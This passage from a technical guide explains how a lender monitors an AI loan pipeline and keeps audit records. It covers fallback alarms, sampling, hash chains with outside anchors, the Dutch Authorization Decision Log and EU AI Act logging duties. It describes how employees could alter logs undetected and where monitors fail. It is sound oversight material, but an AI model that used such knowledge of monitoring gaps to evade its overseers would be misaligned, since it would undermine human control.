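The alarm therefore sounds at 59 fallbacks, a rate of just under 3%. Chance alone would set it off about once in 380 days. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would almost certainly sound on the first day.

A lower limit, here 21, is also useful. A count below it may mean that reader-a has improved or that the pipeline has stopped recording fallbacks, for example because somebody renamed a field.

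The formula understates the variation if fallbacks come in clusters, as time-outs usually do. One short outage can affect every application that arrives during it. The lender should compare the formula's estimate with the standard deviation of its past daily counts. If that is 12, the limit should be 76, because a limit of 59 would trigger an alarm every few weeks.

The past counts also have to come from a period when the pipeline worked. If reader-a was already failing when the lender measured the "normal" 2%, the lender has set its limit as if that fault were normal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked whether organisations had established such baselines at all.

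### What a 10% sample costs

Many organisations keep only some of their traces to save storage. If the lender keeps a random 10% and counts fallbacks in that sample, it has 200 decisions a day to work with:

| | All decisions | Random 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fallbacks per day | 40 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Alarm sounds at | 59 (just under 3%) | 10 (5%) |
| False alarms | One in about 380 days | One in about 130 days |
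| Chance of noticing a doubled rate on the first day | Over 99% | 28% |

The sample produces more false alarms and misses more real changes. If the fallback rate doubled, the lender would wait an average of three to four days for the alarm, and about 80 applications a day would go through a fallback in the meantime. Adding up ten days of samples brings back the limit of 59, but a ten-day total reacts slowly to a sudden change.

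There is a cheap way around this. The pipeline can add every fallback to a running count before it discards any traces, so the alarm uses all 2,000 decisions while storage holds only 200 traces. (Records kept as evidence of a decision are a separate matter.)

Rates calculated from non-random samples need a correction. Suppose the lender keeps every trace with a fallback and a random tenth of the others. On a normal day it keeps 40 traces with a fallback and 196 without, so the fallback rate appears to be 17%. To recover the actual rate of 2%, an analyst has to count each of the 196 traces ten times.

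### Rules that rarely fire

A rule that fires about twice a day needs a different kind of alarm. Its daily count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 (the square root of 2), so the lower three-sigma limit is 2 − 4.2, or −2.2. A count can't fall below zero, so the alarm won't sound even if the rule stops working altogether. A single day without a hit means little, because one occurs by chance about once a week. The upper limit, which triggers the alarm at 7 hits, also works poorly. If the rule began to fire twice as often as it should, the count would reach 7 on only one day in nine.

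Measuring the time since the last hit works better. At two hits a day, the chance that a gap lasts longer than three days is *e*⁻⁶, or 0.25%. An alarm set to go off after three days without a hit would give a false alarm about once every 200 days. For a rule that fires once a month, an equally unlikely gap lasts six months, so the alarm would come too late to help most applicants. The lender can test such a rule by sending an invented application that must trigger it, marked as a test so that it isn't counted.

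Monitoring many rules also produces many false alarms. In focus groups held by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), one bank engineer estimated that the bank had about a hundred times as many rules as models. If the lender monitored 200 rules, each with a 0.26% chance of a false alarm per day, it would get a false alarm about every other day. Engineers who receive many false alarms tend to stop reading them. One team in the focus groups reacted only when several signals changed together, such as when missing values increased and predictions shifted. The lender could similarly give priority to days when both the fallback rate and the reading time rise, but a fault that affects only one measure would then get less attention.

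### Measuring whether decisions are right

On 17 November, every measure in the first table could have been normal. The misread payslip added one fallback to an expected 40 and one hit to the count for R-114. To find mistakes like this, the lender needs measures of correctness:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reading error rate | wrong payslip figures ÷ figures checked |
| Wrong decision rate | decisions that a second review finds wrong ÷ decisions reviewed again |
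| Default rate | approved loans not repaid ÷ approved loans old enough to judge |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large US banks, similarly distinguishes ongoing monitoring, which checks whether a model still performs as expected when customers or markets change, from outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or fixed rules without a statistical basis, so it wouldn't apply to reader-b or R-114, but both need the two kinds of check.

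A lender may learn of a default only months after the decision, and by then it may have replaced both the model and the prompt. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of medical systems, concludes that checks that need known outcomes suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring.

A larger difficulty is that a declined applicant never gets the chance to repay. The default rate can reveal loans the lender should have refused, but not people it should have accepted, such as the applicant in the loan case. Some teams in the focus groups dealt with this by letting the model make predictions for a small group of cases without acting on them. For a lender, that would mean approving some applicants the pipeline would have declined. Teams at a bank and an industrial company told Leest and colleagues that regulation or business risk prevented them from running such experiments.

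The lender can still have people read a random sample of payslips again. The sample should include applications that R-114 did not flag, because a wrong figure can happen to match a wrong declaration. It should also contain enough payslips read by the backup model. A random 200 would include only about four of them, so it is better to draw from each model separately:

| | Payslips checked | Wrong | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
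|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader-a | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5% |
| Reader-b | 100 | 12 | 12% | 7% to 20% |

With these invented results, the lender could change the `degraded` field in its fallback records from "unknown" to "yes". It could not have detected the problem with reader-b from the overall error rate, which is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 12%, or 2.2%.

### How totals mislead

A total can also stay exactly the same while two groups move in opposite directions. Suppose somebody changes the prompt so that the model reads ordinary payslips better but misreads the income statements of self-employed applicants:

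| | Applications | Referred before | Referred after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 120 (7.5%) |
| Self-employed | 400 | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) |
| All | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 200 (10%) |

The referral rate for self-employed applicants has doubled, but an alarm on the overall rate would not go off. In practice, a financial technology team in the focus groups found that one shift in its model's output had given some groups more false positives and others more false negatives. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, also warns that failures often affect only part of the input and don't show up in overall figures.

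Splitting the counts makes small increases harder to detect, because smaller groups need wider limits. With 400 self-employed applicants a day and a normal fallback rate of 2%, the alarm sounds only at 17 fallbacks, a rate of 4.25%. The lender therefore has to choose a few groupings that matter, such as employment type and document format, instead of watching every combination.

A falling referral rate is hard to interpret even within one group. The model may now read payslips more accurately, leaving R-114 fewer false mismatches to flag, or `payslip_income` may no longer reach OPA, so R-114 never fires. Counting the evaluations that had both incomes would show which. Faults like this can last a long time. An engineer at an online retailer told Leest and colleagues that a filter had excluded a quarter of the team's data for a few months before anyone noticed.

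A rising hit rate does not show that a rule has become more useful. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital that redesigned an on-screen advisory. After the redesign, the advisory fired 42,527 times a week, up from 12,872, and 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12. Staff response, measured by clicks on the advisory's link, stayed at 0.67 clicks per patient.

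Measures become less reliable when people have a reason to improve them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Participants in the NIST workshops named it as a major challenge for monitoring. If the lender's managers want fewer referrals, someone might raise the threshold of R-114 from 10% to 30%, and the referral rate would fall at once. The applicant in the loan case, with a difference of 28%, would have avoided the review that led to the mistaken refusal, but an applicant who had overstated their income by a quarter would also have avoided review. A target for cost per decision could similarly lead the lender to choose a cheaper model that misreads more payslips. Such targets are safer if the lender also tracks the error rate in a random sample, which neither change would improve.

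Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A dashboard can easily fill up with token counts and response times because they come with every call, while measuring the reading error rate requires someone to open payslips.

### Evidence from deployed systems

There is little published evidence that monitoring works in live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Of these 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only offline or controlled tests, and nine had an evaluation in live production. The evidence was weakest for generative AI, where it came mostly from vendors. None of the sources monitored a whole system from incoming data to business results, and the difficulty they reported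 most often was finding which component had caused a problem.

In NIST's work, Rao and colleagues list obstacles drawn from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, but they don't test methods. Several of these obstacles would directly affect the lender's measures, including a lack of agreed thresholds, too few cases with known right answers, and logs scattered across many machines. The workshops show what practitioners find hard, but they don't show how often these obstacles cause a missed failure.

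Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that changes in input data and data quality, which serve as early warnings, correlate only weakly with a model's loss of performance. They base this on their own focus groups and another study of how engineers work, so it reflects practitioners' experience more than a measured correlation.

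Their experiment suggests one reason. A model predicted which users of a music service would cancel, and its input showed a drop in user activity. That drop could mean that people were listening less, or that a failed step in the data pipeline had replaced some of their activity with zeros. The researchers simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using the true outcomes. The table shows the average error of three estimates:

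| Actual cause | Assuming no change in accuracy | Assuming users had changed | Assuming the data was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An estimate based on the wrong assumption was worse than one that assumed nothing had happened. The lender would face the same ambiguity if the average payslip income fell, because its applicants might be earning less or the model might be reading net pay. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on older cases with known outcomes, which generally gave better estimates. They tested this on real datasets with simulated faults, under the favourable assumption that engineers had identified the faults correctly. They have not yet tried it in production. Naveed and colleagues still list the reliability of such indirect measures as an open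 problem.

Evidence from hospitals supports alarms based on counts more directly. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarises a study that applied six statistical methods to four systems giving doctors rule-based advice. All six methods found the known malfunctions. This is encouraging for a lender with many rules, but it does not show how many unknown faults the methods would miss.

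In *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics*, Serafini, Al‐Hallaq and colleagues used statistical process control, which includes three-sigma limits, to detect when radiotherapy machines were out of service. The method rarely raised a false alarm and found failures that staff had not reported. But a stopped machine is much easier to recognise than a misread payslip, so this result supports alarms for time-outs and fallbacks more than alarms for wrong answers.

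Many organisations still depend on people to notice wrong answers. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, a member of a hospital's informatics team said that nothing alerted the team to such errors, so it relied on reports from clinicians. An engineer in the 2025 focus groups said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". User complaints also helped reveal Anthropic's misrouting fault. The lender should therefore count complaints and corrections alongside its automatic measures, and store the application number with each one so that an engineer can open the matching trace.

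## What makes a trace fit to serve as an audit record?

The application number on a complaint is of little use if the lender never kept the matching trace or has since deleted it. Missing traces hardly matter for monitoring, because a random tenth of all traces is enough to estimate roughly how often payslip readings time out, and the estimate is still valid after those traces expire. But if the lender keeps only that sample, there is a 90% chance that it has no trace of a particular declined applicant's case.

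An audit record is a record that an organisation keeps as evidence of a decision. It has to meet stricter demands than a trace for monitoring:

| | Monitoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A sample is often enough | Every decision |
| Lost records | Tolerable if few and random | Any loss may be the disputed case |
| Retention | Often weeks | As long as someone can contest the decision, or longer if the law says so |
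| If storage fails | Carry on | Wait, or record the gap |
| Later changes | Rarely a concern | Must be detectable |

### One store or two

The lender could keep every trace in its tracing system for years and use the same store for both purposes. An investigator would see the whole case in one place, with no second record to contradict it. Storage would cost little at this scale. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which measured record-keeping for chains of language models, reports 1,542 bytes per request for records that include hashes but not the models' texts. At that size, 2,000 decisions a day would need about 3 MB, or 1.1 GB a year.

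The stronger objections concern access and reliability. Engineers use the tracing system every day, so many of them could read or delete the evidence. Tracing software may also drop spans when it is busy, because it is designed not to slow down the main program.

Alternatively, the lender can keep a separate audit log that contains the trace identifier and what the lender needs to justify a decision. This log can have its own access rules and retention period, and the lender can make the pipeline wait until each entry is written. Traccia, the product that Naik and colleagues describe, partly does this. It keeps human reviews and incident reports in a separate database, while a background job deletes raw traces after a period that depends on the customer's billing plan.

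Once that job has run, the trace identifier in a review no longer points to a trace. An entry in a separate audit log therefore has to make sense without its trace. For the loan application, it would need the model's answer, the model version and the fallback as well as the two incomes. A separate log is safer for the lender because cutting costs in the tracing system can't then destroy evidence.

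### The Dutch Authorization Decision Log

On 20 August 2026, a Dutch government council introduced version 1.0.0 of a standard for such a log, according to Digital Government's *PGDI introduces 2 new digital authorisation standards* (2026). The requirements below come from the consultation version, *Authorization Decision Log 1.0.0*, which Hofman, van der Meer and Trimpe (2026) published in April, so the final wording may differ.

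The standard covers decisions to allow or deny a request, such as whether a manager may approve an employee's holiday. R-114 would fit if the lender's program queried OPA on whether the application may continue without a review and OPA returned "no".

Every call to the rule engine must produce exactly one record, even if the engine fails to reach a decision. A refusal does not count as a failure. The software must write the record regardless of the sampling flag in the `traceparent` header, because that flag applies only to traces for monitoring. If a component sends the same record twice, the log must keep only one copy.

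Because each call must produce one record, a nightly job that sent 500 applications to the engine in a single call would leave one record for all of them. Hofman and colleagues advise against grouping unrelated decisions like this, because other logs could no longer refer unambiguously to a single decision.

The rule engine should also save the record to durable storage before it returns the decision. This is a recommendation, so an organisation with a good reason could return the decision first. If the engine then crashed before saving the record, the applicant would have a decision without a record. OPA carries this risk by default because it holds entries in memory for minutes.

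The standard requires each organisation to define "durable storage" for itself. Hofman and colleagues give examples that range from a write to the local disk to copies on several machines. Their binding rules do not cover the integrity of the log, though they recommend append-only storage (which accepts new records but no changes) and hash chains.

### Four levels of detail

The standard has four levels of detail, each of which includes the previous ones:

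| Level | What the record adds | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request and response | Incomes of €3,200 and €2,300, result "review" |
| 2 | Exact version of the rules | Bundle 2026-11-03.2 |
| 3 | All other information used | Reference to reader-b's answer |
| 4 | Engine version and configuration | OPA's version and settings |

The OPA entry for R-114 already has the information for level 2 if the lender keeps its old bundles. Level 3 should make it possible to replay the decision if the engine still behaves the same way, and level 4 is meant to remove that condition. Higher levels take more storage and expose more data, so Hofman and colleagues advise choosing a level for each use. The lender might choose level 4 for loan decisions and level 1 for access to its staff calendar.

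Reader-b fits awkwardly into this scheme. In the standard's examples, an information source is a system that the rule engine consults, such as a personnel database. In the loan case, the lender's program obtained the payslip figure and put it in the request, so on a literal reading the log could reach level 3 without mentioning reader-b. The lender should add the reference anyway:

```
"adl.core.information": {
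  "payslip-reader": { "span_id": "e2079b4c6d1f8a35" }
}
```

The identifier belongs to the span of the model call, and the lender has to store the model's answer where someone can find it by that identifier. The standard also allows references by version number or time, which work for sources that can return their old contents on request. They wouldn't work for reader-b, because the model may answer differently the second time and the provider may withdraw the version. For the same reasons, the standard's level 4 "full, guaranteed replayability" can apply to R-114 but not to the reading of the payslip. The lender also can't record the configuration of the provider's servers.

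### Saving the record before returning the decision

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested whether saving each decision before answering prevents lost records. The test used Oathpost, a system that decides whether AI agents may take actions such as issuing a refund. Oathpost saves each decision in a database before it answers, and returns an error if it can't.

Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network cuts and full storage, and compared what the callers had received with what the database contained. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a caller was in the database exactly once.

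Shaw then changed one setting so that the database confirmed each write before the data had reached the disk. Over five runs in which the database crashed, it lost seven decisions that callers had already received. A lender that defined "durable storage" as "the database confirmed the write" could lose records in the same way. Shaw also cites the developers of a gateway for language models, who reported that their first background queue for audit records had silently lost data in production.

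The opposite mismatch was much more common. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the caller, and another 4,548 arrived after the caller's two-second deadline. A record of a decision therefore does not prove that anyone acted on it. The entry for R-114, for example, does not show that a reviewer received the case, so the lender also needs a record from the case-management system.

When the system was lightly loaded, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time on each decision. Each record had to wait for the one before it, which limited one customer's log to a median of 58.5 decisions per second. That rate would be a serious limit for a busy website, but the lender's 2,000 daily decisions would take only 34 seconds. All the measurements come from one laptop, and Shaw did not test power cuts.

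The lender also has to decide what happens when it can't save a record. By default, Oathpost lets the calling program go ahead with the action and write a "gap marker" to its own disk, which shows that the action ran without a recorded decision. The program can instead be set to refuse the action. The lender should choose refusal, because a loan application can wait in a queue until storage works again.

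### A chain of three records

Saving a record on time doesn't prevent someone from changing it later. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable. Each record gets a hash, or fingerprint, of its own contents combined with the hash of the record before it. Here is a chain for the loan application, with shortened, invented hashes:

```
start value: GENESIS

1  reader-b read payslip LN-20418: 2,300
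   hash of (GENESIS + record 1) = 5f1c

2  R-114 fired: declared 3,200, payslip 2,300
   hash of (5f1c + record 2)    = a83e

3  reviewer declined LN-20418
   hash of (a83e + record 3)    = 27d9
```

Suppose an employee changes the figure in record 1 to 3,200 to hide the misreading. An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets c402 instead of 5f1c. If the employee also replaces the stored hash, the second hash no longer matches, because it depends on the first. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because the hash of record 3 depends on record 2's hash, a83e.

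An employee with full access to the log could recalculate all three hashes. The altered chain would then pass the check, unless someone else had kept an anchor, which is an outside copy of an original hash. For example, if an outside auditor had received 27d9 on the day of the decision, the new final hash would not match it.

An anchor is also the only protection for the end of the chain. If the employee deletes record 3, the first two records still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that a third existed. In a test described in *CATP*, Zhou (2026) deleted the newest records from a log of AI agents' actions, and the software still accepted the chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this is wrong for the newest records.

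Zhou also tested an anchor taken after 400 of 600 records. It exposed a cut to 350 records but not a cut to 550, because it did not cover the last 200. More frequent anchors leave fewer records unprotected. If the lender's 2,000 decisions were spread evenly over 24 hours, an hourly anchor would leave up to about 83 of them unprotected at any time. The lender also has to check that each anchor reaches the outside party, because Zhou's software prepares anchors but leaves publishing them to the user.

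*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports similar results for a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested, but not at the last event. It could not expose a fork, in which the log's owner keeps two valid versions and shows them to different people. With an outside anchor, the system detected every attack in the test.

The lender could anchor its log cheaply by printing the latest hash on each decision letter. Every applicant would then hold a copy of the hash that no employee could change. Few applicants would check it, but an employee who wanted to rewrite the log could not know which ones would.

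### False and missing records

An anchor cannot show that a record was true when it was written. The chain above is valid even though 2,300 is the wrong figure, because its hashes protect what the lender wrote down, and nobody has compared that entry with the payslip.

Information can also be lost before the software calculates the hash. Zhou gave the software two commands that differed only in how they divided text into parts. The software joined the parts with spaces before hashing, so both commands got the same hash, although they produced different output. The lender would have a similar problem if its code logged only the number from reader-b's answer, because the chain would protect the number but not the words around it.

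A digital signature shows which key signed a document and that the document has not changed since, but not that its contents are correct. Zhou created validly signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to, for example by giving a different decision. The verification program accepted five kinds of contradiction because it checked the signature without comparing the contradictory fields with the log entry. It rejected all five after Zhou added those comparisons. An auditor should therefore ask what a verification program compares, as well as whether the result was "valid".

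A record that the software never wrote leaves no break in the chain. Every chain in Shaw's test passed verification, and Shaw found the seven lost decisions only because the callers had kept their own lists. As with missing traces, the lender can find such gaps by comparing the log with its case-management system, as long as that system doesn't get its list of decisions from the log.

### Two audit designs for AI systems

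Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its use. Their design has three layers:

- a capture layer, in which small pieces of code report events such as a test result or a change of prompt;
- a storage layer, which adds the events to a hash chain;
- a use layer, with which auditors check the chain and search it.

People can add records of their own. An approval, for example, states who allowed a model to be used, why, and under what conditions.

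Such a record would be useful in the loan case, where the lender had never compared reader-b with reader-a and no span shows who made reader-b the backup or why. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would show which model version and prompt the chatbot used and who had approved them, but the bank would still have to investigate why it gave that advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of events does not show which one caused another.

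The paper also presents a small Python library that implements part of the design. For calls to a running model, the library stores the response time, hashes of the request and answer, and optionally a short preview of the text. The lender could not recover reader-b's answer from the hashes alone. The library has no encryption or access control. The paper calls the overhead modest but gives no measurements, and it does not test the library against faults or tampering.

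Naik and colleagues demonstrate Traccia on a loan-approval assistant. At startup, the program labels the assistant a high-risk system. One check then blocks requests that contain suspicious instructions, and another replaces personal details such as e-mail addresses. Traccia adds hashes of the model's input and output to the trace, and staff can record their reviews. The lender could later export this evidence as a single file with its own hash.

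The paper calls the result "tamperproof", which is too strong, because someone who can change both the file and its hash can make them match unless another party holds a copy of the original hash. Traccia finds personal data by searching for patterns, which works for e-mail addresses but could easily miss an employer's name. If the lender hashed the original text and kept only the redacted version, nobody could check that version against the hash. Naik and colleagues report no measurements of overhead and no tests of these protections.

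### What protection costs

Other systems provide some measurements:

| System | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Recording with a hash chain on one processor core | About 44,600 events per second |
| CascadeLedger | Recording, per request | Median 0.24 ms |
| CascadeLedger | Linking records to hashes, per request | Median 0.41 ms |
| CATP | Checking an action against a policy and saving the decision to disk | About 85 ms extra per action |

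These figures suggest that calculating hashes takes very little time. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that its chain was 93 times slower than a plain list in memory, but each event still took only about 0.02 ms. The figures come from different machines and cover different work, so they don't show which system is best.

Waiting for the disk seems to slow the system far more. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 requests per second when it held records in a buffer, and about 242 when it saved each record to disk before continuing. Even so, another 85 ms would add less than 2% to the five seconds that reader-b took to read the payslip.

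### Keeping inputs while deleting personal data

To replay a decision, the lender needs its inputs, but it also has to delete personal data that it no longer needs. A hash chain makes deletion harder, because removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. If the lender stores the payslip elsewhere and puts only its hash in the chain, it can delete the payslip and still verify the chain.

The records the lender keeps determine what it can check later. It can replay R-114 with only the rule and the two incomes, but to show that reader-b confused net with gross pay, it needs either the payslip or the model's exact answer. If that answer was "Net pay: 2,300", the lender could delete the payslip early, along with the name, address and tax details on it, and still have good evidence of the mistake.

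Hofman and colleagues recommend using references instead of copies where possible. This works well for rules, because a bundle number contains no personal data and the lender can keep old bundles indefinitely. For personal data, a reference only moves the problem to another system, which must keep the old values for as long as the audit record depends on them. If the lender referred to a credit score held by another company and that company deleted it, the reference would be useless. The standard therefore requires organisations to keep sources available for as long as the records that refer to them.

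Another remedy is to encrypt each applicant's inputs with a separate key and store them apart from the log. Few employees need access to the keys, and the lender can make the data unreadable by destroying the key, even if encrypted copies remain in old backups. This fails if someone has kept a copy of the key. Accidentally losing the key would permanently destroy the evidence for an application that may still be in dispute.

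The lender could also replace a value with a keyed hash, which is calculated using a secret key. Someone could work out an income from an ordinary hash by trying every plausible amount, but an outsider without the key can't test guesses against a keyed one. If the applicant later produced a payslip, the lender could hash its figure with the same key and check whether the result matched the record.

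A keyed hash does not allow a replay, because R-114 can't determine from two hashes whether the incomes differ by more than 10%. Anyone with the key can still test guesses at an applicant's income. If the lender used one key for everybody, applicants with equal incomes would have equal hashes, which would reveal that their incomes match. Including the application number in the calculation prevents these matching hashes.

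The lender could combine the three remedies. Its audit log would refer to the rules by version and contain a keyed hash of the payslip, while encrypted storage would hold the incomes and the model's answer. If the hash and the encryption both used keys created only for this application, destroying those keys would make the encrypted data unreadable and prevent anyone from using the hash to test guesses about the payslip.

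The chain would still show that R-114 fired on 17 November and that a reviewer declined the loan the next day, but not that reader-b had read the wrong line. The lender should therefore check for open complaints before destroying any keys.

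## What do regulators require to be recorded?

The law partly determines how long the lender should wait before destroying those keys. Few legal texts name the records that a trace contains. Most require an organisation to be able to do something later, such as explain a refusal, and leave the organisation to work out which records it needs.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to log. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke marks up the changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

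### What a high-risk system has to log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to include events that are relevant for:

- noticing that the system may have become a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a "substantial modification";
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its launch;
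- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The provider is the organisation that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. The lender is both, because it built its pipeline for its own use.

The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit, so the lender has to use the three purposes to work out what to record.

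The case for logging fallbacks is strong because the records can show which applicants were affected by a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the lender assessed the pipeline with reader-a and added reader-b later, it may have made such a change, and only the fallback records show which applicants the changed pipeline handled. Article 15 mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as a way to make a system robust, but it doesn't require a record of their use.

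Rule hits help the lender monitor the model, because a misread payslip first has a visible effect at R-114. Token counts are harder to justify. A low count can reveal that the payslip text was missing, but the lender could also detect this by logging the document's length.

Outside biometric identification, the Act does not explicitly require a log of who reviewed a case or what they changed, even though Article 14 requires a design that lets people override the system and stay aware of automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as the reviewer who trusted the €2,300 did. Without such a log, the lender would find it hard to show that its reviewers ever disagreed with the model.

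### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law in particular may require earlier deletion.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for lending, since an applicant may complain later. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after launch. An authority investigating in the fifth year could therefore read how the pipeline was meant to work, but might find no record of what it did to a particular applicant.

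Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the documentation that this law requires. The same law may therefore set how long they must keep them.

Neither article mentions sampling. If the lender's traces count as the logs the Act requires, deleting nine out of ten of them after a day would be hard to reconcile with a six-month minimum. The lender can avoid the question of whether they count by keeping a separate audit log of every decision as its log for the Act.

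Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control. The lender controls its own spans but not the logs held by the company that runs reader-b. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The lender could use that agreement to require the model company to report faults like Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, with the identifiers of the affected responses.

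### The new dates

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the main duties for many high-risk systems would have started. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) places credit assessment in the first of these groups:

| High-risk systems | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in credit, employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
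| Systems in regulated products, for example medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some existing systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 is covered only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, which the Act words as "significant changes in their designs". A lender that replaces models and prompts every few months would be unwise to count on this exception. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not anyone modifies them.

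The duties to report incidents (Article 73) and explain decisions (Article 86) probably have no practical effect on lenders before December 2027, although this is not explicit in the text. Both articles are in a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems. The amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the logging duties and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so those rules do not yet apply to credit.

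### Are hand-written rules an AI system?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" that execute operations automatically. R-114 is a clear example because a person chose the comparison and the threshold, and the software only calculates the result.

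It is less clear whether larger sets of rules count as AI. The same recital includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" if they infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example, and people wrote the rules of those systems too. A Drools application in which hundreds of rules trigger one another is closer to such an expert system than R-114 is.

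The lender's pipeline combines rules with a model. The Act regulates systems rather than single components, so whether it covers R-114 depends largely on where the lender draws the system's boundary. If the whole pipeline is one system for evaluating creditworthiness, it contains a model that infers, and R-114 is part of a high-risk AI system. Rule hits relevant to the purposes in Article 12 then belong in the system's logs.

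The lender might instead call the payslip reader the AI system and treat OPA as ordinary software next to it. It could also argue that the reader isn't high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment. But the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision, and the misread €2,300 led to the refusal. The exemption also never covers systems that profile people, and automatically evaluating someone's economic situation can count as profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

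Treating the pipeline as one system is safer and adds little work, because the lender already needs R-114's log to understand the model's effect. A lender that used only simple rules would have no logging duty under the Act, even though its refusals would affect applicants just as much.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A single misread payslip would probably not count as a serious incident.

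A lender could have to report a pattern of misreadings. Suppose reader-b misreads payslips that include parental leave pay, and the lender refuses loans to many mothers as a result. If this breached EU equality law, the lender would have to report it as soon as it had established a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

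Within those 15 days, the lender would want to know how many applicants were affected. Its fallback records would show which applications reader-b handled, and the stored answers would show which figures it returned. Article 73 does not mention any of these records, so a duty to keep them is an inference.

The article is more explicit about preserving evidence. After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. An engineer who finds the fault and immediately overwrites the prompt could break this rule despite good intentions. Keeping every old prompt and rule bundle makes a quick repair much less risky.

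The report usually goes to a national authority. If a financial institution's AI system is directly connected with its financial services, that authority is the national financial supervisor. Orrick explains that under the amendment, some reports go to the EU's AI Office instead, mainly those on systems built by the same company as their general-purpose model. The Act excludes systems supervised by financial authorities from this group.

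### Explaining a decision to the applicant

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so a refusal by a human reviewer can qualify.

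In the loan case, a useful explanation could be short:

> A language model extracted an income of €2,300 from your payslip, but you had declared €3,200. Because these figures differed by more than 10%, an employee reviewed your application and declined it based on the lower figure.

The applicant would probably see at once that €2,300 was the net pay. But to write these three sentences, the lender needs the model's answer, a record that R-114 used it, and the reviewer's reason. The Act requires the explanation but does not explicitly require any of these records. It is also unclear whether the lender would have to mention that a backup model read the payslip.

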